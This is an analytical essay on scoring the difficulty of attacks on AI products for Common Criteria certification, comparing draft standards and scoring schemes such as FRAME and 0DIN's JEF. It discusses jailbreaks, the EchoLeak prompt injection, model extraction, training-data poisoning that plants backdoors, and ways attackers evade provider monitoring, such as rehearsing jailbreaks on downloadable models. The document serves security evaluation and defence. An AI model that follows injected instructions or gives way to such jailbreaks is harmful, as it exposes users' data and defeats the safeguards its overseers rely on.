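### An international standard in preparation

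The closest counterpart to the smartcard scoring document is ISO/IEC 25959, "Application of attack potential to deep learning-based technology", which is still in preparation. Deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, underlies today's language models and image classifiers. *Evaluation of AI-Based Technology*, the abstract of a talk at the International Common Criteria Conference (ICCC) in Rome on 1 October 2026, describes the standard's progress.

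Speakers at the same conference in Doha in 2024 and in Songdo in 2025 proposed a new framework for evaluating AI security. The project was approved in 2025 with support from eight national standards bodies, and it belongs to the security evaluation working group of the joint ISO and IEC committee for information security. Eight editors from China, Korea, Japan and the United States lead it. One of them was the speaker in Rome, but the abstract doesn't say which one.

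The editors are developing realistic attack scenarios and want to calculate the attack potential each one requires, so that the level of assurance can match the attacks a product has to withstand. The abstract mentions data poisoning, adversarial examples (inputs altered to make a model err) and model inversion (reconstructing training data from a model's answers). The talk was also meant to cover language models and AI agents.

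The abstract doesn't give the project's stage in ISO's procedure, the factors, the point values or a complete list of attack classes. It is therefore unclear whether the standard will keep the general table's five factors, rate identification and exploitation separately, or score a transferable attack differently from one that works on a single product. The editors may later propose further projects to validate the scores on a model target of evaluation. Until someone validates them, there will be little evidence that two laboratories using the scores would agree.

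### The French proposal and a protection profile

ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, started a working group in 2025 with French evaluation laboratories and other organisations to develop methods for evaluating products that contain an AI model. According to ICCC's *French Proposal for Evaluating Products Integrating AI* (2026), the group has produced approaches that build on the Common Criteria, with some extensions, and don't target a particular use or evaluation level. The group is now seeking international approval for them.

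The abstract doesn't describe the extensions, which would show where French laboratories think the existing procedure falls short. A generic method could apply to both an office assistant and a medical image classifier, but it would probably leave the definition of a successful attack on each to the security target.

*Agnostic AI Protection Profile in the Era of the EU AI Act* (ICCC, 2026) proposes a modular protection profile for systems that use machine learning. A protection profile is a reusable set of security requirements for a type of product. The paper says that current evaluation methods concentrate on exploiting the model itself. It argues that a laboratory can certify an AI system through vulnerability analysis and traditional penetration testing, provided the tests focus on assets specific to AI.

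They take their definition of these assets from prEN 18282, a draft European standard that lists them in a binding annex. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC sent their draft, *Artificial intelligence*, to their members for comment in May 2026. The draft supports the cybersecurity requirements that the EU's AI Act sets for high-risk AI systems. It covers data poisoning, poisoned pre-trained components, adversarial examples, attacks on confidentiality and model flaws. For each, it has sections on preventing, detecting, responding to, resolving and controlling attacks. Its testing chapter includes red-team exercises, assumptions about what the attacker knows, and acceptance criteria.

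The profile's abstract calls prEN 18282 a harmonised standard, but in May 2026 its catalogue entry listed it as not harmonised. Products that follow a harmonised standard are presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. prEN 18282 was also still a draft, with publication planned for 12 January 2027, and if the list of assets changes, the profile may have to change too.

### Where the approaches differ

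| Approach | What it covers | How it deals with attacks on AI |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 25959 | Deep-learning technology, including language models and agents | Attack scenarios, with a score for the attacker each one requires |
| ANSSI's working group | Products that contain an AI model | The Common Criteria with extensions |
| Modular protection profile | Systems that use machine learning | Traditional penetration tests of AI-specific assets |
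| prEN 18282 | High-risk AI systems under the AI Act | Measures and tests for each type of attack |

The profile's approach should work well when an attacker has to break into something. If the assets include the model's weights and training data, a tester can look for a way into the server that stores the weights and try to change files in the developer's storage. The existing point table can rate both attacks. The approach could also cover prompt injection if internal documents count as an asset, because a tester can replace the model with an obedient stand-in, as suggested for EchoLeak.

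It fits less well when the attacker doesn't break into anything. Someone who publishes 250 poisoned documents on the web never touches the developer's systems, and someone who copies a model from its answers may be a paying customer. In both cases, the tester would have to examine how the developer collects data or how the service limits its customers. Whether the profile requires this depends on how it defines the assets and the threats to them.

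Jailbreaks are the hardest case, because the only safeguards may be the model's refusal and a filter. Failed attacks on a model are weak evidence of security, as the retests of published defences showed. But if the security target claims that users can't get certain answers, a laboratory has to attack the model and its filters to test that claim. It could then use ISO/IEC 25959 to rate the attacks that succeed, so a profile and a scoring standard could be used together.

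prEN 18282 also has a different purpose from a Common Criteria evaluation. Its introduction states that nobody can eliminate all cybersecurity risks and that the draft offers no guarantee against every attack. If a provider can't reasonably use a particular technique, it may choose another measure and justify the choice in its documentation. A Common Criteria evaluator couldn't accept such a justification for an exploitable vulnerability.

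The introduction also describes the attackers as "unauthorized third parties". Someone who jailbreaks an assistant is normally an authorised user, so it is unclear from this wording alone whether the draft covers jailbreaks, though it has a separate section on threats to generative AI.

### A score that averages five ratings

*Analysis of attacks on AI systems* (Campus Cyber and Hub France IA, 2026) offers a simple score for how easy an attack is, for organisations that need to compare attacks but not certify anything. Each attack is rated from 1 to 3 on five criteria, where 3 is the easiest for the attacker. The paper's fact sheets aim to help cybersecurity and AI specialists understand each other.

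| Criterion | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Weeks to months | Several days to a week | A few hours to a day |
| Resources | Considerable, typical of a state | Those of an organised group | None in particular |
| Expertise | Very advanced skills or specially built tools | Simple techniques or public tools | None in particular |
| Knowledge of the system | Complete | Some | None |
| Access | Administrator or similar rights | An internal user's account | General public |

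The score is the average of the five ratings, rounded to the nearest whole number. A result of 3 means the attack is easy, 2 means medium and 1 means difficult.

The group's example is a public chatbot that keeps learning from its conversations, which an attacker uses to feed it material that changes its behaviour. This takes little time and no special skills, resources, knowledge or access, so all five ratings are 3 and the score is 3. A well-known case is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that began posting racist messages in 2016 after Twitter users sent it many of them. Microsoft switched it off within 24 hours.

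The scores on the group's other sheets show what the average conceals.

| Attack | Time | Resources | Expertise | Knowledge | Access | Average | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained chatbot, general example | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3.0 | 3 |
| Retrained chatbot, sheet on Tay | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2.6 | 3 |
| Altering an assistant's document database | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2.6 | 3 |
| Jailbreak | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2.8 | 3 |
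| Poisoning training data | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2.4 | 2 |
| Copying a model from its answers | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2.0 | 2 |

In the database attack, the attacker changes entries that an assistant retrieves to answer questions, so that users get wrong information. The group rates access at 1 because the attacker needs the rights of a highly privileged insider. This requirement stops nearly everyone else, but the other four ratings are 3, so the average is still 2.6. An attack that anybody could carry out by chatting with a public bot gets the same score.

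An attack scores 3 whenever four of its ratings are 3 and one is 1, so no single obstacle can prevent an otherwise easy attack from scoring 3. The Common Criteria tables avoid this problem in extreme cases because their "none" and "not practical" entries override all other factors.

Rounding the average also removes information. Five criteria with three levels each give 3⁵ = 243 possible combinations, of which 21 score 1, 201 score 2 and 21 score 3. A jailbreak that takes an expert seven hours would rate 1 for expertise and 3 for the other four criteria, so it would score 3, the same as one that takes ten minutes. If the expert needed three months, the time rating would fall to 1, the average to 2.2 and the score to 2. These jailbreak ratings are illustrative and do not come from the group.

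Campus Cyber and Hub France IA call their ratings subjective and tell readers to adapt them to their own organisations. They also expect the time criterion to become outdated quickly, because an attack that took a day three years ago may now take less. The five separate ratings are more useful than the average, since an organisation can see from them which obstacle it is relying on.

### Existing severity scores applied to language models

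Security teams already have several scores for ranking vulnerabilities. Mansour Bahar and Wazan (2024), in *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks*, examined whether these scores can distinguish between attacks on language models. They collected 56 attacks from research papers and online databases, eight for each of seven types: jailbreaks with access to the model's internals, jailbreaks without such access, prompt injection, evasion, model extraction, poisoning, and model inference, in which the attacker finds out whether particular data was used in training.

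They applied four scoring systems. CVSS is the severity score used for EchoLeak. DREAD averages ratings out of ten for damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability. The OWASP Risk Rating combines more factors, including the attacker's skill and the damage to the victim's reputation. SSVC sorts vulnerabilities by how urgently they need action.

Three language models rated every factor for every attack. Mansour Bahar and Wazan averaged the ratings and reviewed the models' reasoning. To check the method, they had the models score nine ordinary software vulnerabilities that already had official ratings, and the scores were close to the official ones.

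For DREAD, variation was measured with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation as a percentage of the mean. Damage varied by less than 10% within five of the seven attack types, and by 10.87% and 13.45% within the other two. Exploitability, affected users and discoverability varied by around 10%. Only reproducibility varied noticeably more in some types, reaching 21.06% for prompt injection.

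CVSS and SSVC both gave many of the attacks the same rating. All eight model extraction attacks received a CVSS score of either 6.8 or 8.6, and all eight evasion attacks received either 5.9 or 7.5. SSVC put 47 of the 56 attacks in its most urgent category, which would do little to help a security team decide which to address first. Mansour Bahar and Wazan conclude that many of the scoring factors, particularly those with a fixed set of values, are poorly suited to attacks on language models, and they call for more flexible scores.

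The small variation may have other causes. Averaging three raters smooths out differences. The models also tended to repeat themselves, and GPT-4o gave two attacks identical ratings until the researchers asked it for distinct ones. Attacks in research papers are probably those that work well, so they may actually be similar in severity.

The ratings are also noisy. One paper on leaks of personal data is listed under both model extraction and model inference. Its OWASP rating is High in one list and Critical in the other, although the two entries may refer to different parts of the paper. A stronger test would have several human evaluators rate the same attacks independently, to show how much of the variation comes from the raters.

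A severity score would not replace attack potential, even if it separated the attacks clearly, because much of such a score describes harm, as Microsoft's severity classification does.

### Multiplying the conditions an attack needs

*FRAME* (Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai, 2025) proposes an automated risk score for systems that use machine learning. The owner fills in a questionnaire about the system's design, its protections and the harm an attack would cause, with a particular kind of attacker in mind, such as a customer or an employee. FRAME converts the answers on protections into numbers between 0 and 1 for how well each condition for an attack is met, such as the ability to alter training data or the amount of detail the model's outputs reveal.

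FRAME then multiplies the numbers for all the conditions an attack needs. For example, the attack on the document database might need five conditions, with the four besides access set to 1. For an outsider who can't change the database, access is 0, so the product is 0, while the average would be 0.8. For an administrator, access and the product are both 1. The product therefore shows that the attack is a danger from insiders but not from outsiders, which the French average can't do.

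Multiplication can also exaggerate the combined effect of moderate obstacles. Five conditions at 0.7 each give 0.7⁵ = 0.17, about the same as one condition at 0.17 with the other four at 1. An attacker might overcome five moderate obstacles more easily than one that almost rules the attack out. The result also depends on how finely someone divides the conditions, because counting one moderate obstacle as two lowers the product.

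FRAME next takes the logarithm of each product and rescales the results so that the least feasible attack on the system gets 0 and the most feasible gets 1. For example, three attacks with products of 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2 get scores of 1, 0.5 and 0. If better protections reduce every product to a tenth of its value, the scores stay the same, apart from the effect of a tiny constant that FRAME adds to avoid taking the logarithm of zero. The scores can therefore be used to rank the attacks on one system, but not to tell whether the system has become safer. An evaluator who has to decide whether a system withstands a given attacker needs the values before rescaling.

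In the last step, FRAME multiplies feasibility by the attack's success rate in published experiments and by an impact rating, then converts the result to a scale from 0 to 10. If no experiment closely matches the system, FRAME uses less similar ones and gives them less weight.

The success rates come from a database that Shapira and colleagues built by having ChatGPT extract results from research papers. When they checked 50 random records by hand, the average accuracy score was 0.8. Computer vision accounts for 56% of the publications and at its peak had ten times as many papers as language processing, so the evidence on language models is probably thin.

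Shapira and colleagues tested FRAME on six applications, including an email security system, and report that its results closely matched experts' analysis. This supports using FRAME to set priorities, as they intended, but doesn't show that its score could support a verdict.

### A score for jailbreaks that work on many models

FRAME assesses many attacks on one system. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation Framework (JEF)* does the reverse and scores one jailbreak method across many models. 0DIN runs a bounty programme for jailbreaks and wanted a consistent way to rank them. Its formula is

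score = 10 × (0.25 × vendors + 0.15 × models + 0.30 × subjects + 0.30 × quality).

The first three terms are the shares of tested vendors, models and subjects on which the method works. Quality is the average rating of how detailed and correct the answers are. In 0DIN's example, a method works on three of five vendors, seven of ten models and two of three subjects, with an average quality of 80%. The score is 10 × (0.15 + 0.105 + 0.2 + 0.24) = 6.95.

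The score rises when an attack is transferable, which addresses a gap similar to the one GlobalPlatform's expert criticised in the smartcard method. But the score depends on which models 0DIN tests. Some models are so easy to jailbreak that 0DIN doesn't accept a method that works only on models from xAI, Mistral and Cohere.

JEF has no term for the attacker's time, skill or money. A jailbreak that took ten minutes to find and one that took 100 hours get the same score if they work equally well. An evaluator therefore couldn't use JEF to decide how strong an attacker a product can withstand, whereas FRAME at least accounts for what a particular attacker can do.

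The weighted sum has the same weakness as the French average. A method that worked on every vendor, model and subject but produced worthless answers would score 7.0, although 0DIN's minimum quality for bounty submissions, 70% or 80% depending on the test, would normally exclude it. A jailbreak that gets perfect answers on one forbidden subject from one model would score 3.65, if 0DIN tested ten models from five vendors and the method couldn't be adapted to other subjects. Yet a laboratory evaluating that one model could fail the product because of that jailbreak alone.

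## Rating attacks that are cheap, transferable and soon outdated

Until ISO/IEC 25959 is finished, an evaluator assessing an AI product would probably start from the general Common Criteria table. The scores below come from applying that table to the four attacks. They are illustrations, and no laboratory has issued them.

| Attack | Illustrative score | What an evaluator could test | What the score left out | How the attack aged |
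|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model extraction: the last layer of OpenAI's babbage | 13, Enhanced-Basic | Recover the layer and have the developer compare it with the real one | Fees and the number of queries | OpenAI and Google restricted the interface features it relied on |
| Data poisoning: 250 documents | 4, Basic (22 if waiting time counts) | The developer's data filters, and the product's limits on a deliberately backdoored model | The number of documents an attacker has to place, and who knows the trigger | A planted backdoor can last as long as the model, and later research produced backdoors that run commands |
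| Prompt injection: EchoLeak | 10, Enhanced-Basic | Every route by which data can leave, with an obedient stand-in for the model | The number of organisations exposed, and whether a victim has to act | Microsoft finished its repair in May 2025, but ShadowLeak used the same combination against ChatGPT |
| Universal jailbreak | 6, Basic, if found in seven hours; 16, Moderate, if found in three months | Attacks by experts and search programs within a fixed budget | Differences in effort below one day | Developers block reported jailbreaks, and testers find similar ones |

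These totals can't be used to rank the attacks, because they assume attackers with different starting knowledge. The scores for extraction and EchoLeak include the work of discovering the attack, while the poisoning score assumes an attacker who has read the 2025 paper. If every attacker starts with published instructions, most of the differences disappear. Extraction and poisoning then both score 4, and a layman who copies a jailbreak or sends a ready-made EchoLeak email scores 0.

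### Why nearly all of these attacks land in the lowest band

The totals are low for reasons that apply to almost any attack on a public AI service. The argument has five steps.

1. Anyone can use the service, so the window of opportunity scores 0. Attackers can learn how it behaves by using it, so knowledge of the product scores 0. An ordinary computer is enough, so equipment scores 0.
2. Only elapsed time and expertise can then add points.
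3. A published script removes most of the time and expertise an attack needs. A program that searches for attacks removes some of both even when nobody has published a script.
4. One successful attack is enough to fail a product, so the easiest attack decides the verdict.
5. The easiest attack will therefore nearly always score 9 points or fewer, and the product will fail at every level.

When only time and expertise count, an attack has to take at least this long to reach each band:

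| Attacker | Enhanced-Basic (10) | Moderate (14) | High (20) | Beyond High (25) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layman | over 2 months | over 4 months | impossible | impossible |
| Proficient | over 1 month | over 3 months | over 5 months | impossible |
| Expert | over 2 weeks | over 2 months | over 4 months | over 6 months |
| Multiple experts | over 1 week | over 1 month | over 3 months | over 5 months |

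Malacario and colleagues give 57 as the highest possible total. Knowledge, opportunity and equipment account for 30 of those points, so an attack that scores 0 on all three can reach 27 at most. To pass at AVA_VAN.5, an assistant would have to resist such attacks for more than five months from experts in different fields, or for more than six months from a single expert.

EchoLeak might count as the work of multiple experts, because getting past the classifier and finding gaps in the web filters take different skills. It would then score 12 points instead of 10.

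In the EU, an AI assistant could not normally claim the top two levels, AVA_VAN.4 and 5. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482* (2024), which set up the EU's Common Criteria scheme, limits certificates at those levels to smartcards and similar devices, hardware with a protective casing, and products covered by listed protection profiles, which so far concern remote electronic signatures. A national authority can approve exceptions. An assistant could therefore normally claim at most AVA_VAN.3, and every attack that works against it would have to score at least 14.

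The least certain part of the argument is how much automated attackers lower the score. People still solved scenarios that Nasr and colleagues' search program couldn't. The easiest attack on a well-defended product, such as the final version of Anthropic's second classifier system, may take an expert weeks.

Publishing an attack on ordinary software also lowers its score, as with the hypothetical document server. But once the developer fixes the flaw, the next attacker has to find a different one from scratch. Blocking one jailbreak may leave similar ones easy to find, as UK AISI expected with GPT-5.6, so the next attack on an AI product is likely to start with a low score too.

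### The case that the low score is correct

One could argue that the table works properly. If a layman can get forbidden instructions from an assistant by pasting in a published text, the assistant doesn't resist attacks by laymen, and no certificate should imply that it does. Evaluators would treat a router with a public exploit the same way.

Developers can also improve their results under this table. An assistant that takes an expert three months to jailbreak can still meet AVA_VAN.3, and developers can make security claims that don't depend on the model's judgement, such as those the stand-in test checks.

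This reply is convincing on the verdict, but it doesn't explain why the table puts some attacks in the wrong order. Alibaba's reported copying campaign outscored DeepSeek's only because it lasted longer, and the click version of EchoLeak could score lower than the more dangerous zero-click version. The table also misses much of developers' progress because it has no time step shorter than a day. The pass mark could stay strict while the table ordered attacks better and used a finer scale below that mark.

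### Changes to the factors, tried on the four attacks

Evaluators could score discovery and use separately, as they do for smartcards. The next table applies the smartcard points to the same cases, and its scores are also illustrations. An ordinary computer counts as standard equipment, and planting the poisoned documents counts as the discovery phase.

| Attack | General table | Discovery | Use | Smartcard total |
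|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction of babbage's last layer | 13 | 11 | 8 | 19, Basic |
| EchoLeak | 10 | 9 | 5 | 14, no rating |
| 250 poisoned documents | 4 | 5 | 2 | 7, no rating |
| Jailbreak found in seven hours | 6 | 7 | 2 | 9, no rating |
| Jailbreak found in three months | 16 | 11 | 2 | 13, no rating |

The smartcard method is stricter. A product vulnerable to EchoLeak goes from passing at two levels to failing at all of them, and one vulnerable to the three-month jailbreak goes from passing at three levels to the same result. The smartcard bands suit attacks that receive points for inside knowledge, special samples and laboratory equipment. An attack by a single expert with public information and an ordinary computer receives at most 12 points for discovery. If the script makes the attack trivial to repeat, the total is at most 14, and a product needs 16 to pass at any level.

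The split is still useful without the bands, because the points for use indicate how much protection remains after an attack is published. The most protection remains against model extraction, because a second attacker still has to send millions of queries.

Counting query fees would correct another omission, but the result depends on where the thresholds are set. If evaluators applied the €10,000 limit for standard smartcard equipment to query fees, the $4 extraction from ada and the estimated $8,000 extraction from gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 would both count as standard. ENISA also points out that its equipment prices aren't the cost of an attack. If evaluators instead added a point for each full tenfold increase above $10, the $8,000 attack would earn 2 extra points. Its total would rise from 13 to 15, and the service would pass at AVA_VAN.3, even though a rival company could easily afford the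 attack. A provider could also lower its own security score by cutting its prices.

Awarding points for money can also count the same effort twice. In Anthropic's public challenge, a participant won $20,000 for a universal jailbreak. The prize paid for the participant's time and expertise, which the table already counts. Fees paid to the provider and the number of queries are separate from that effort. Of the two, the number of queries is probably the better measure because it doesn't change with prices and the provider can observe it.

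Malacario and colleagues describe the window of opportunity as including the attacker's need to remain undetected, for example until a monitoring system notices the attempt. A provider that notices attacks and closes accounts could therefore earn points for its product.

In the earlier extraction example, a proficient attacker who has the method needs 40 million queries, and each account can send ten a second. An evaluator might count accounts as copies of the product because the provider closes each one afterwards. With 100 accounts, the queries take about 11 hours. Using up 100 copies makes the window "difficult", which adds 10 points to the 3 for expertise, for a total of 13. But the attacker can use 50 accounts instead. The queries then take about 22 hours, the window is only "moderate", and the total is 7. Without counting accounts, the total would be 4, so closing them adds 3 points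 and leaves the attack in the lowest band.

The provider would deserve more points if replacement accounts were hard to get. The resellers in Anthropic's reports had many, so an evaluator should first check how quickly a tester can open new ones. Detection also matters less if attackers can rehearse a jailbreak on a model with downloadable weights, where nobody is watching, and try it on the monitored service only once it works there.

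If evaluators rated a class of attacks instead of a single instance, a product could not pass just because its developer had blocked the exact text that the evaluator found. UK AISI already does something similar for jailbreaks by measuring how long its experts take to find any universal jailbreak. In model extraction, the class would include the slower method that works without log probabilities. If a provider removed only the log probabilities, the evaluator would rate that method, which needs about 485 million queries instead of 33 million for a model with the dimensions of the smallest LLaMA.

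The hard part of rating a class of attacks is deciding which attacks belong to it. If the class is "any jailbreak", a single rude answer could fail the product, but if it is "this jailbreak and close paraphrases", the developer can pass by training a filter on paraphrases. Defining the class by its outcome works better, for example as any outside message that causes internal data to reach a stranger. The evaluator would use the successful attacks as evidence about the class and give the class the score of the easiest one.

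An adjustment for transferable attacks would have to lower the score. More points mean a more difficult attack and so a stronger product, so adding points would reward a developer for having the same weakness as its competitors. One method is to divide the attacker's working time by the number of products the attack works on. If the three-month jailbreak worked on five companies' assistants, each assistant would account for 18 days. The points for time would fall from 10 to 4 and the total from 16 to 10, and the assistant would pass at two levels instead of three.

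The evaluator of one assistant can't know how many others the jailbreak will work on, though, and a score that counted them would depend on competitors' safeguards. The EU scheme instead deals with shared weaknesses after certification. Under the European Commission's rules, a national authority that learns of a vulnerability can have certification bodies check whether it affects other certified products. The check doesn't change the score, and it covers only certified products.

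When software replaces an attacker's expertise, the evaluator has to decide whether to rate the program or the person. For smartcards, ENISA lets evaluators rate complex software developed for an attack either as bespoke equipment or by the time and expertise it took to write. Under the general table, the two options can give the same result for an AI attack. An attack by a layman who runs a privately written search program scores 7 points for bespoke equipment. An attack by an expert who needs a week to write the program scores 6 for expertise and 1 for time. Once the author publishes the program, it may score 0.

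The choice of definition therefore makes little difference to the verdict, except under one smartcard rule. ENISA states that an attack using bespoke equipment should be rated at least Moderate. That makes sense for a very expensive laboratory machine that few people can operate, but anyone can copy software. Under this rule, a product could pass at several levels until somebody leaked the attack software.

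The restricted hacking capabilities of GPT-5.6 would also count as bespoke, because OpenAI controls who gets them. An attack that needed them would get 7 points until somebody jailbroke GPT-5.6, so the rating of the attacked product would depend on GPT-5.6's safeguards.

### Whether a changed scale still means anything

One objection to these changes is that a scale loses its meaning if people adjust it until products pass. Someone who buys a router and an AI assistant certified at the same level should be able to assume that both withstand the same attacker. If evaluators lowered the threshold for Enhanced-Basic from 10 points to 6 for AI products only, the jailbreak that took seven hours would become a residual vulnerability at AVA_VAN.1 and AVA_VAN.2. Two products with very different resistance would then carry the same label.

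This is a strong objection to changes that only add points, but not all the changes above do that. Counting fees and accounts raises totals, but dividing effort among several targets lowers them, and the smartcard points turn some passes into failures. A standards group could protect itself by agreeing on the factors before anyone uses them to score a product, and by first trying them on old cases where evaluators already agree about the difficulty.

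Other reasons for revising the table are unrelated to pass rates. Malacario and colleagues suggest adding metrics to make estimates of attack potential more objective, and writing a user guide so that evaluators interpret the factors in the same way. The abstract of a September 2026 ICCC talk, *Rethinking the Common Criteria Certifications in the Artificial Intelligence Era*, argues that roles, processes and activities will evolve with AI rather than disappear, but it doesn't specify which parts of the scoring should change.

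It seems safer to leave the sum and the bands unchanged and report other measurements next to them. The certification report could list the queries, fees and expert hours an attack took, and the other products it worked on. A score of 6 would still be a failure, but readers could tell a ten-minute jailbreak from a seven-hour one.

### Applying the smartcard cut-off date

Applying the smartcard cut-off date, after which developing a technique no longer adds points, would also change the scores of AI products. If the expert who found the three-month jailbreak spent two months developing a general technique and one month adapting it to this assistant, only the last month would count after the cut-off date. The total would fall from 16 to 10, or to 7 if a proficient person could do the adapting. The same assistant, unchanged, would then pass at two levels with a total of 10, or at none with a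 total of 7, instead of at three.

For AI, the agreed date would have to come quickly. The current version of the smartcard document is dated 16 December 2025, almost 20 months after the version it replaced (ENISA, 2025). In UK AISI's tests, safeguards against jailbreaks changed much faster, between two systems released six months apart. Certification bodies could set an automatic date for AI attacks, such as the day a working description becomes public, and allow developers to argue for exceptions. This would sometimes penalise a developer who had had no time to respond, but attackers would already have the description.

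A cut-off date is also useful only if someone has recorded the attacks that used to be too difficult. FMV, the Swedish defence agency that runs the country's certification scheme, requires evaluators to report residual vulnerabilities only from the next band above the level they tested, which is Enhanced-Basic in an AVA_VAN.2 evaluation. The three-month jailbreak rates as Moderate, so the evaluator wouldn't have to report it. If the cut-off later reduced its score to 7, there might be no record that the certified assistant had this weakness. For AI products, it would make sense to report every successful attack, whatever its band.

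### What the EU scheme requires after certification

An EU certificate is valid for up to five years, or longer if a national authority approves. The European Commission's regulation sets no minimum period and requires certification bodies to consider the product's characteristics when deciding how long a certificate lasts. A certification body could therefore certify an AI assistant for six months.

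Two other rules fit AI less well. Certified products must be strictly identical to the one the laboratory evaluated, which is difficult if the operator replaces the model every few months. The scheme covers products, so an assistant offered only as an online service may fall outside it.

A certificate holder that learns of a possible vulnerability has to record it and analyse its impact. Where applicable, the analysis includes an attack potential score, which the holder compares with the certified level. The time allowed depends on how critical and exploitable the vulnerability is. If the vulnerability is likely to affect the product's conformity with its certificate, the holder sends the certification body a report on the risks and possible remedies. The next steps depend on the score and on whether a repair is possible.

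- If the vulnerability is residual, the certificate stands, and the holder has to make sure that changes in the operational environment don't make the vulnerability exploitable.
- If it is exploitable but repairable, the holder proposes a repair and the certification body reviews the certificate.
- If it is exploitable and nobody can repair it, the certification body has to withdraw the certificate.

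For prompt injection and jailbreaks, whether a product can keep its certificate can depend on whether evaluators rate a single instance or a whole class of attacks. A developer can usually block the particular text that somebody reported, which repairs the vulnerability if it is defined as that text. If the vulnerability is defined as the model's tendency to follow instructions in a stranger's email, the UK National Cyber Security Centre's argument implies that developers may never be able to repair it completely, and the product would lose its certificate.

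The second reading would rule out nearly any product whose security target relies on the model's judgement. It wouldn't rule out a product that claims only to limit what a misled model can do, because its developer can close a newly discovered route for data.

The certification body can also suspend a certificate while it waits for a remedy. A suspension lasts up to 42 days, and a national authority can extend it to a year in total. The certificate remains formally valid during the suspension, but the holder must inform buyers and publish the reasons, apart from details that would help attackers.

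A developer who expects to patch a product often can have the laboratory assess a patching procedure during the original evaluation. The European Commission's rules then distinguish between kinds of patch. If a patch affects only functions outside the target of evaluation, the certificate holder reports it and the certificate doesn't change. If it makes a minor change agreed in advance, the holder submits it to the laboratory for review. If it fixes a confirmed vulnerability with critical effects, the holder can install it immediately while the laboratory re-evaluates the product. In each case the holder has five working days to report or submit the patch.

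This would suit a classifier that the developer updates against new jailbreaks, as long as the security target describes the updates. Urgent patches would still be a burden, because each one leads to a re-evaluation, and a provider that blocked one critical jailbreak a week would submit 52 a year. Malacario and colleagues already describe maintaining a certificate as a heavy burden for the developer, the laboratory and the certification body.

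### Events that should trigger a new rating

The EU rules differ for a changed product, a newly found vulnerability and a new threat to an unchanged product. The right-hand column below lists suggestions for what a laboratory should repeat for an AI product.

| Event | What the EU rules require | Tests worth repeating |
|---|---|---|
| The developer retrains or replaces the model | An impact analysis, and a re-evaluation if the change is major | Jailbreak, injection and extraction attempts, and checks of new training data |
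| The developer updates a filter | The agreed patch procedure, or else an impact analysis | Known attacks, an adaptive attack on the new filter and the refusal rate for harmless requests |
| The developer connects a new tool or data source | An impact analysis, and a re-evaluation if the change is major | The stand-in test for every route by which data can leave |
| Somebody reports a new attack | A record, an impact analysis and, where applicable, a score | The reported attack and variants of it |
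| A better attack method appears, but the product stays the same | A reassessment by the same laboratory, which can reuse results that still apply | Adaptive attacks using the new method |

The European Commission's 2025 amendment defines a change as major if it may weaken the assurance that the certificate expresses, and as minor if it doesn't. Retraining a model should normally count as major, because the developer can't predict all its effects. For example, Khaled and colleagues found that hardening image classifiers against altered images usually made them easier to copy. Several minor changes can add up to a major one, so a certification body should review a year of small filter updates together.

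A certificate holder can also request a review within nine months of expiry, or at any time to reconfirm that the product resists current attacks. National authorities must check at least 4% of certificates each year. They choose the sample by risk, but if they chose 4% at random, a certificate would have about an 18% chance of being checked in five years. Most new ratings will therefore depend on what the holder notices and reports.

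Attackers' tools can also improve without any event the holder would notice. A search program becomes stronger whenever somebody runs it with a better language model, even if nobody publishes a new technique. It would be reasonable to repeat the automated attacks on a fixed schedule, perhaps every six months, and whenever a clearly stronger attacking model becomes available. This costs less than a full evaluation because the laboratory can rerun its earlier programs. Certifiers are discussing ways to repeat less work, and the ICCC (2025) conference programme included talks on continuous assurance and on "delta evaluation" for fast-changing software.

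### How long a repair remains useful

AI may also shorten the useful life of patches. *A New Way (Undiscovered) to Evaluate, Certify and Maintain Products*, an ICCC talk from October 2026, claims that patching has become less effective because attackers use AI to compare the old and new versions of a program within minutes and discover new vulnerabilities. The abstract contains no data, so it is unclear how often attackers do this or how well it works.

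A patch can plausibly help attackers, because it changes the part of the program that contained the flaw, and comparing the two versions can show them where to look. Customers who haven't installed the patch are then exposed, and similar flaws nearby become easier to find. The EU rules protect details of how to exploit a vulnerability, but the holder can't keep the patch secret from customers who have to install it.

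A patch can greatly lower the score of an attack on the unpatched version. If a proficient person could use the patch to find the document server's flaw within a day, an attack on an unpatched server would score 4 (3 points for expertise and 1 for access) instead of 12. At AVA_VAN.2, the flaw would change from residual to exploitable on the day the patch came out. An evaluator rating the older version should therefore assume that the attacker has the patch.

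The claim matters less for AI products that run on the provider's servers, such as Copilot, because customers receive no program to compare. Attackers could still probe the repaired service to learn what changed, but they would see only its answers.

When a model with downloadable weights gets a safety update, attackers have both the old and new versions, and owners of older copies may never update them. Khilar's backdoor scanner already relies on comparing two versions of a model. It is an open question whether a similar comparison could reveal which jailbreaks the update was meant to block, and evaluators of these models have reason to test this.
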